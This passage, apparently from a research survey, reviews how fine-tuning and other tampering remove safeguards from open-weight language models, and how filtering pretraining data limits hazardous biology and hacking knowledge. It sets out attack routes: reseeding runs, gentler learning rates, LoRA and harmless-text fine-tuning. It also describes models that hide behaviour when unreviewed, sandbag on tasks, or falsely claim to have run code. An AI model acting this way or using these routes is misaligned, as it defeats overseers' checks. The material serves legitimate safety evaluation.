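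That conclusion is right, but the theorem only rules out an exact match. A prompt could produce a quite different internal state and still lead to the same harmful answer. Whether steering and prompting succeed on the same models therefore has to be tested. The correlations Che and colleagues found suggest they often do, at least for unlearned versions of one Llama model.

### Fine-tuning as a search for hidden behavior

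Fine-tuning can also help a tester find behavior that appears only in unusual situations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a bad behavior but let the training change only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They reason that a model which already has the behavior will pick it up under this restriction, while other models need more of their weights to change. They measure this by dividing the behavior's score after restricted training by its score after unrestricted training.

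The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a hidden bad habit, such as failing to mention obvious dangers. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. Ten prompt-based attacks brought out the habits no more often in these models than in control models that lacked them. When 5% of the weights could be changed, every model with a hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control.

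The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. It didn't do this on the researchers' test prompts, and only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. Training only 5% of the weights brought out 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them did. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had looked for but not found. The difference disappeared when all the weights could change, because the model could then learn any of the three behaviors.

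This is better evidence about ordinary models than the altered ones provide, but it concerns a different problem. The model's false claims about running code were already part of its function, and a long enough search for prompts found them. Kane and colleagues therefore show that changing a model can reduce the sampling problem, but not that two models with the same outputs respond differently to change.

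The method would suit outside auditors of closed models, because a provider could offer it through a fine-tuning service without revealing the weights. An auditor would still have to guess what kind of behavior to look for, though the examples needn't match it exactly. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

### How far a tampering evaluation can be trusted

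A tampering evaluation has the same weakness as any other behavioral test, because the tester can try only some of the possible modifications. In the two-weight example, the learning rate alone could determine whether Network A passed. Real attacks also vary in their training data, number of steps and method. Casper and colleagues point out that trying every combination would take too many resources, and that nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely leave out. Most studies have used fine-tuning, although pruning, quantization and merging the model with another can also weaken its safeguards.

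Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the reasoning behind such a test. The testers stand in for attackers, so their failure is reassuring only if they are at least as capable as those attackers. A well-funded team may be more capable than any lone terrorist, for example. This condition is easier to keep meeting for a closed model, because its developer can repeat the test whenever fine-tuning methods improve and act on the result. The developer of an open-weight model would have to anticipate everything the research community might invent later.

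Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. There may be too few training examples, or they may show how a human would do the task when the model would do better in its own way. A model might also deliberately underperform on a dangerous task, which is called sandbagging. Training that penalizes the poor performance normally removes this. But Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. If the model sandbags only on one of the other five, the training may never correct it.

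Shared tools would make such tests easier to run and compare. *TamperBench* (2026), for instance, provides a common toolkit and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models. Few developers report such tests so far. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported any tampering evaluation, although other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

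## Training models to resist tampering

The developer of an open-weight model can't filter what a downloaded copy writes, so any protection against fine-tuning has to be in the weights before release. Ordinary safety training tries to make the harm H(w) from the weights w small. Tamper-resistant training also tries to keep H(m(w)) small for every fine-tuning run m that an attacker has the resources to carry out. The goal is for a model's refusals, or its ignorance of a dangerous subject, to survive later training.

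A defense against tampering is only worth having if the model stays useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant to misuse but also useless. Tests of a defense therefore have to measure the model's ordinary abilities as well as its resistance to tampering.

### How TAR simulates an attack

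Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), includes simulated attacks in training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text toward random values. They then trained the model for 750 rounds to make the unlearning last.

In each round, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copies on different datasets for 64 steps, as an attacker might. It measures how much hazardous knowledge each copy has recovered and calculates which small changes to the original weights would have left the copies with less. It then applies those changes to the original weights and discards the copies. Over many rounds, the weights should reach a region where such attacks recover little.

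Written as a formula, TAR minimizes

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(w))] + λ_retain · L_retain(w),

where attack(w) is the weights after a simulated attack and E is the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still bad at the hazardous material. L_retain rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts from where it started. The two λs set the balance.

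An exact calculation would have to trace how a change in w alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed change d to the weights, so that attack(w) = w + d, and ignores that d depends on w. The next round simulates the attacks again from the new weights, which partly makes up for this.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible next tokens hindered the simulated attacker for all 64 steps. The more obvious choice, rewarding the model for making the attacker's training loss as high as possible, worked less well. The loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so the attacker only had to keep going.

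The table shows the results on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. Random misdirection is an earlier unlearning method.

| Subject and model | General knowledge | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, random misdirection | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
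| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, random misdirection | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, random misdirection | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On these averages, TAR resisted tampering far better than any earlier method, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points. It did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

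### Retests by other researchers

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and an earlier defense, RepNoise, under slightly changed conditions. When the paper first appeared in December 2024, TAR's developers claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on tests against 28 attacks.

The simplest change was to run three of the TAR paper's attacks, each 1,000 steps long, five times each with different random seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to only about 45%. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the undefended model's score, so an attacker could break the defense by repeating an attack with different seeds.

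Some attacks on TAR probably failed because the first few steps of fine-tuning produce enormous gradients, and the resulting jumps in the weights seem to wreck the model. When fine-tuning began with gentler settings, it was stable and reliably recovered most of the score. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on an instability that an attacker can avoid with standard techniques.

Fine-tuning the model only on the retain set, the harmless text on which TAR was supposed to preserve performance, also brought back the hazardous knowledge. As with other unlearned models, this suggests that the knowledge had been there all along. An early version of the TAR model revealed it even without changes to the weights. That version scored about 25% on the standard test, but over 45% when the questions came in Llama's usual chat format and graders read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became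 oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Part of the dispute is about averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology tests, 20 used the same dataset with varying settings, and only two used LoRA. TAR's developers themselves reported that LoRA largely broke the defense. Those two attacks have little effect on the average, but a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked.

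RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled those examples, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection.

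A revised version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning and reports tests against 26 attacks. It acknowledges that TAR's resistance varies against LoRA-style training and unfamiliar learning rates.

The table shows how many fine-tuning steps Rosati and colleagues used to restore hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each of several defenses had been applied, with the final WMDP score in brackets. The runs of 510 steps seem to have reached the limit of the experiment.

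| Defense | Smallest learning rate | 5 times larger | 10 times larger | 30 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of language memory | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| Representation rerouting | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| Random misdirection | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

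TAR does slow the attacker down. Except at the smallest learning rate, it lasted two to four times as long as the other methods, but that was still only 66 to 126 steps. Most of the fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' tests took 16 steps or fewer, which may explain why TAR did well there, with the best tampering attack bringing it to only 36%.

Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Papers that introduce defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred training steps at most. The gap is smaller than it looks because one step usually processes many examples. At 64 examples per step, as in some of the attacks on TAR, 300 steps use 19,200 examples. But TAR's original claim was also in steps, so the difference in units doesn't explain its gap between 5,000 and a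 few hundred.

### A search for the worst case

Most of these disagreements come from testing a few attacks at fixed settings. *TamperBench* instead searches for the settings that do the most damage. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all.

Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data to represent accidental damage. Three fine-tune it directly on harmful data, one of them in several languages. Another three, called jailbreak-tuning, train the model to comply when a request has a particular form. The last attack changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

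A grader scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pair, the researchers report the most harmful setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this cap, the search can select models that comply with everything but are too damaged to give useful answers. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

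Even with the cap, every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning was close behind, averaging 0.82 against 0.84. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, with little loss of ability.

It is unclear whether a developer's usual post-training makes a model more or less resistant to tampering. After tampering, the Qwen3 chat models generally scored lower than their base models, but the Llama 3 chat models scored higher than theirs, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

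Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses, using weights published by the defenses' developers. Of these defenses, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from formatting, because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. When a grader accepted such answers, the score rose to 0.24.

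This makes TAR's improvement difficult to interpret. The harmfulness score depends partly on the quality of the answers, so a model with damaged abilities might score lower without being any more resistant. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. With a second grader, and averaging over the malicious attacks instead of taking the worst one, TAR scored 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. An attacker might therefore need to search longer for an attack that works against TAR, although the worst-case results show that such attacks exist.

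The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves, to three models each, using the settings from the original papers. Four defenses changed the average score under malicious attack by at most 0.04 on two models. TAR lowered that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1, and the models still became harmful after tampering.

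A developer of one of these defenses could fairly object that the settings didn't suit the new models. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on the data mix used for CTRL did just as much damage as CTRL, so the method itself may not be at fault. The researchers partly addressed this objection by searching for better settings for two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned both against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful data, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

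Tuning helped under the weaker attack. Booster's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR version's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. But under the full attack, every harmfulness score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

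These tests cover only refusals, so they don't show how well defenses prevent unlearned knowledge from returning. They also cover mostly small models. In a preliminary test of harmful fine-tuning on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both slightly above the smaller models in their families, so size alone doesn't seem to offer protection.

### What a budget of steps means

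Booster's results on Qwen3-8B show why a claim of tamper resistance needs to specify how much training and harmful data it covers. The tuned model was quite safe after 64 steps of training with 2% harmful data, but unsafe after longer training with more harmful data.

Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims with the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that the safe is impossible to open. In the notation of the safety claim, M is the set of permitted tools and B is the 15 minutes.

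Defense papers usually give B as a number of steps, which is a poor measure of effort. A step on a large batch of long texts with a large model takes far more computation than a step on a few short texts with a small one. The number of steps an attacker needs also depends on the training settings. In Rosati and colleagues' experiment, attacking the same unlearned model took 120 steps at one learning rate and 20 at another.

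The dollar cost of an attack is more informative than the number of steps. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study of a different kind of safeguard cost about $200, or two cents per step. At that price, the 66 to 126 steps that broke TAR would cost between $1 and $3, and the 5,000 steps in its original claim would cost $100. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

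These prices are for small models. The total cost is the cost per step, which rises with model size, times the number of steps. According to the essay, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with size. Tamper resistance could become a real obstacle if larger models needed many more steps, but it would matter even less than it does now if they needed fewer.

A budget should also cover the search for a good attack. An attacker who tries 40 settings of 500 steps each would pay about $400 at two cents per step, though only the first attacker has to pay this. Gathering harmful training data might be a larger obstacle than paying for computing, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this limits attackers.

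A test with a single cutoff also doesn't show when a model became harmful. A model that becomes harmful at step 10 and one that becomes harmful at step 490 both fail a 500-step test. *TamperTest* (2026) therefore introduces software that tests a model throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results in one number, the tamper resistance integral. This would help a developer compare two defenses, but someone would still have to decide how much resistance is enough.

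### Why training can be slow

The goal of model immunization is to make fine-tuning a model toward harm take many steps. Some researchers have tried to work out mathematically when this is guaranteed. Zheng, Bai and colleagues developed a framework for linear models based on the curvature of the loss in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), and also tested their method on deep networks.

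The idea is easiest to see with two weights, a and b. Suppose that the attacker's loss is

L(a, b) = ½(1000a² + b²),

so the model is as harmful as possible at a = b = 0. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − 1000η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.002, a grows with every step and training fails. The attacker has to keep η below that, which means that b shrinks by less than 0.2% per step. At η = 0.001, halving b takes 693 steps.

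The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 1,000 here. If κ were 1, the attacker could choose a learning rate that reached the target in one step. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, the squared distance to the target after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times the original squared distance. This limit falls slowly when κ is large, so immunization methods try to make κ large for harmful data.

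In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out, however, that the formula gives only the greatest distance that could remain, so a large κ allows slow training but doesn't guarantee it. If the model in the example starts at a = 1 and b = 0, one step at η = 0.001 takes it straight to the target, even though κ is still 1,000. Network B, the lopsided network from earlier, behaved similarly. It was very steep in one direction, and that direction led to the attacker's target.

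They therefore prove a lower limit on how much of the attacker's loss must remain after t steps. It has the form

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) · (initial loss) − (a term that grows with the gradients along the way),

for learning rates in the useful range, with losses measured from the lowest value the attacker could reach. The guarantee is strong only if κ is large and the gradients are small. In other words, the model should start on a plateau, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce the attacker's loss. In the example, the gradient has size 1,000 at the bad starting point (a = 1, b = 0) and only 1 at the good one (a = 0, b = 1).

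A plateau alone wouldn't be enough either, because, as Rosati and colleagues note, an attacker can take larger steps. At the good starting point, the steep direction prevents this, because larger steps would make *a* diverge as soon as it moved slightly from 0. A defense of this kind has to make the loss gentle in the directions that help the attacker and steep in some others.

Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a training method called BECON. It takes one small trial step toward harm and penalizes the model according to how much that step would help the attacker, somewhat like a one-step version of TAR. It also increases κ, estimating curvature from the sizes of gradients on small groups of harmful examples, which takes little compute. They report that BECON resists harmful fine-tuning and the relearning of removed knowledge while mostly preserving general ability and the capacity for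 harmless fine-tuning.

The theory's proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which a language model doesn't have. Increasing the curvature of the loss also gives less protection against a better optimizer. In Rosati and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps the best gradient-based method needs grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so increasing that curvature 100 times makes the attack only about 10 times longer.

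An attacker can also reshape the loss before training. In the example, replacing a with a new variable c = √1000 · a gives L = ½(c² + b²), which has a condition number of 1 and takes one step to minimize. Rosati and colleagues' proof that attackers can undo such defenses generalizes this trick. Their defense, SpecDef, takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, but it slows training on every kind of data, so it would hinder the hospital's fine-tuning as much as an attacker's.

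### Whether to keep trying

Rosati and colleagues conclude that resisting determined attackers will require methods that do more than slow training down. Casper and colleagues raise the broader possibility that training a finished model can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. The retests of TAR are consistent with this, since harmless text was enough to bring back the hazardous knowledge. A defense that leaves the knowledge in the weights has to block every route to it, including routes that don't involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want with less effort by manipulating its prompts or internal activity.

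But researchers have tried only a small part of what is possible. Casper and colleagues note that methods like TAR each train against a narrow class of attacks, and that training against a wider variety might produce more general resistance. Developers could also run this training for much longer, or during pretraining. They could also study models that never learned a dangerous subject because developers filtered it out of the training data, and train other models to resemble them internally. Nobody has thoroughly compared the many existing methods, so some of the failures may come from poor settings.

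A defense can also be useful without stopping a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues point out that preventing accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would be real progress, as long as developers claim no more than that. In *TamperBench*, a defense called CRL lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did nothing against malicious attacks.

Current defenses may be most useful in fine-tuning services for closed models. A provider can limit the number of steps, choose the learning rate and screen out most harmful data, so it can hold attackers to the limits that a defense needs. The weaker attack in *TamperBench*, with 64 steps and 2% harmful data, is much closer to this situation than to an open-weight release. With open weights, the attacker sets the limits, and the defenses that outsiders have tested so far add at most a few hundred steps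 to an attack, which cost very little on a small model.

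## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering instead removes the relevant documents before training, so the model never learns their contents. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful curation of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

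The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking, the effect was much smaller, probably because hacking depends less on specialist facts.

### Why missing knowledge should be hard to restore

A model can get the facts in its answer from its weights or the prompt, or infer them from other facts it has learned. After unlearning, the facts often remain in the model's weights, which is why training on harmless text can bring them back. If the training data never contained the facts, harmless text can't restore them, and anyone who wants to add them to the weights has to find documents that contain them and train the model on those.

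So fine-tuning a filtered model on harmless data shouldn't push its harm above the limit τ in the safety claim. Fine-tuning on dangerous data still can, because a model can learn a dangerous subject like any other. We can't predict from this argument how much data and training that takes. It could be 100 steps or 100,000.

Several things could make this number low. Filters miss some documents, and a model that knows a lot of general biology already understands most of the concepts in a specialist paper, so it may need only a few examples to learn the rest. A model can also work some things out for itself. It can probably write a particular sorting program it has never seen, although it can't deduce a person's phone number.

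### How the filter worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous or closely related biology. A program kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each was really about the unwanted subject, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in plenty of harmless text.

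Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a model did, so filtering adds little computation for a developer who is training a model anyway, but a developer with a finished model would have to start training again from scratch.

The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which used more specialized text. The weak version did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions erred on the side of removing too much.

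Despite this, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Of the other four, the researchers tested two levels of general biology separately and left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap with the hazardous material. The hospital might need a model that knows virology, so these results don't show what it would lose by using a filtered one.

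### What the models still knew

The main test of hazardous knowledge was again the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores of 60% or 70% after an attack, like those in the tests of TAR, are still good evidence of knowledge, but a rise from 28% to 40% might only mean that a model got better at guessing.

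The researchers therefore used two improved versions. The first kept 868 questions, after dropping those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

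The researchers compared filtering mainly with circuit breaking, listed in the earlier tables as representation rerouting. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. They applied it to the unfiltered model, with and without an extra kind of adversarial training. The table shows which approach held up better in each test.

| Test | More resistant approach |
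|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, no attack | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Answers rated separately, no attack | Filtering, slightly |
| Prompt with 16 sample questions and answers | Circuit breaking |
| Automated search for attack prompts | Filtering, on average |
| Changes to internal activity | Depends on the question format |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Filtering |
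| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Fine-tuning plus such a passage | Neither |

Filtering held up clearly better than circuit breaking under fine-tuning. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of hazardous biology than before, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. It is also the most useful result for the hospital, because its own fine-tuning shouldn't accidentally bring back hazardous knowledge.

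### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the deliberate attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same documents that had supplied the list of terms. They ran the attack four times, twice with LoRA and twice with all the weights, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best defenses added after training.

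They did not test TAR, which they considered too resource-intensive and delicate. Testing it would probably not have changed the findings much, because TAR failed quickly in other researchers' tests, although those tests used different models and attacks.

The attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

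O'Brien and colleagues expect that good training data will be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. They suggest that gathering it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. This is plausible, but the $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Actually dangerous material might be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute, though only one group would have to do this work if it then shared the fine-tuned model.

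The result also may not hold for larger models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard WMDP test, barely above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. None of the models had instruction training or was competitive with other models of its size. A more capable model might learn the missing facts from fewer examples, or infer more of them from the biology it knows.

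The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the rewritten versions into the final part of training. This seemed to slow later fine-tuning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

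### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They meant the questions to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

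Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even when they were given the abstract, so it complements filtering. Models with both defenses also resisted sample-question prompts and changes to their internal activity better than models with filtering alone. But every combination of defenses failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

A tester can find this weakness by putting a relevant document in the prompt, without modifying the model. A test that asks questions without supplying such a document will miss it. Missing this weakness matters more now that many models can search the web and find the document themselves.

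O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact, but less convincing if the person needs help to understand and combine dozens of technical papers. Their experiment didn't test that case, because each question required only one short passage.

The same property can be useful for a closed model. A provider could keep sensitive biology information out of the weights and store it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. With open weights, anyone can connect the model to any documents they have.

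### Filtering for toxicity and in larger models

Filtering works less well against bad behavior that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss work by Maini and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini's models and found that filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

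Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and those facts appear in only a small part of the training data. It doesn't need such facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier finding that 100 harmful examples, too few to teach a model much biology, can make a chat model comply with most harmful requests.

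Removing harmful text may even make safety training less effective, if the model has to recognize harmful behavior to avoid it. Lu and colleagues' OLMo experiment is consistent with this, since the version trained on harmful scenarios and critiques was the most resistant to later training.

Evidence from large commercial models is thin. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked that it worked. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss card that it had filtered the pretraining data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that on most biological risk benchmarks, even before any malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss performed at a level that another open-weight model had already reached or nearly reached. So the filter didn't leave gpt-oss with noticeably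 less biological knowledge than other open-weight models, but this comparison can't show how much the filter achieved, because those models differ from gpt-oss in many other ways.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI published a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Antipov, 2026, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*). *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the long first stage on general text.

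Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company hadn't set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and said it would publish the weights by November 4.

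Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which reproduces real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. According to Antipov, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. The scores in the second column below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

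| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests the test had 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, filtering lowered the score by only two tasks, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. With several times as many tasks, the difference would be more reliable but still modest. Post-training without the filter raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 of them.

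### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Fixing a bug requires understanding how a program behaves on unexpected input. Exploiting the bug requires the same understanding, plus writing more code and testing it repeatedly until it works. A coding model practices nearly all of this on harmless tasks. According to Antipov, Moonshot believes that better programming, debugging and persistence over long tasks improve a model's hacking ability even without training on security.

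Hacking is therefore more like the sorting program than the phone number. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of the documents without measurably reducing the model's abilities outside biology. To reduce hacking ability similarly, Moonshot might also have to remove material on debugging and low-level programming, which would defeat the purpose of a coding model.

Moonshot also applied its filter late. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The released model got less additional practice at hacking than the unfiltered version, but it can't be ignorant of hacking the way the biology models were of their subject.

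### What the 81.0% certifies

Moonshot's score shows that the released model can solve about four in five of the company's tasks under the company's test conditions. It doesn't mean that the model can break into four in five programs. Antipov points out that the model already had the vulnerable code and a hint, with no strict limits on time or the amount of text it could write. An attacker often starts with much less.

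The predecessor's results depended heavily on the test. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 with ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this benchmark measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete exploit. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32%. But it never ran arbitrary code in 41 tasks on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On Moonshot's test, which also requires running arbitrary code, K3 succeeded a third of the time.

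In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it aims to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says the released model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier calls this argument serious but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because it relies on an internal test.

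Even if the comparison is right, it covers only the unmodified weights. To support a claim about modified versions, Moonshot would need to know how the model scores after someone fine-tunes it on security tasks. By Moonshot's numbers, the filtered model is less than 5 points behind DeepSeek's, so recovering half of the lost 9.5 points would bring it level. A shortage of data might slow an attacker in biology, but it would probably slow one much less in security, where ordinary material is widely available and legitimate to study.

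Two days after the announcement, Antipov wrote that nobody yet knew how hard restoring the skill would be, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method was robust. No outside group seems to have published a fine-tuning test of the model since. Moonshot is in the best position to run one, because it has both the filtered and the unfiltered versions. It could give the filtered version increasing amounts of security training and record how much it takes to reach 90.5%. If a few hundred steps were enough, the filter would have given little more protection than the defenses that developers add after training.

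## OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss

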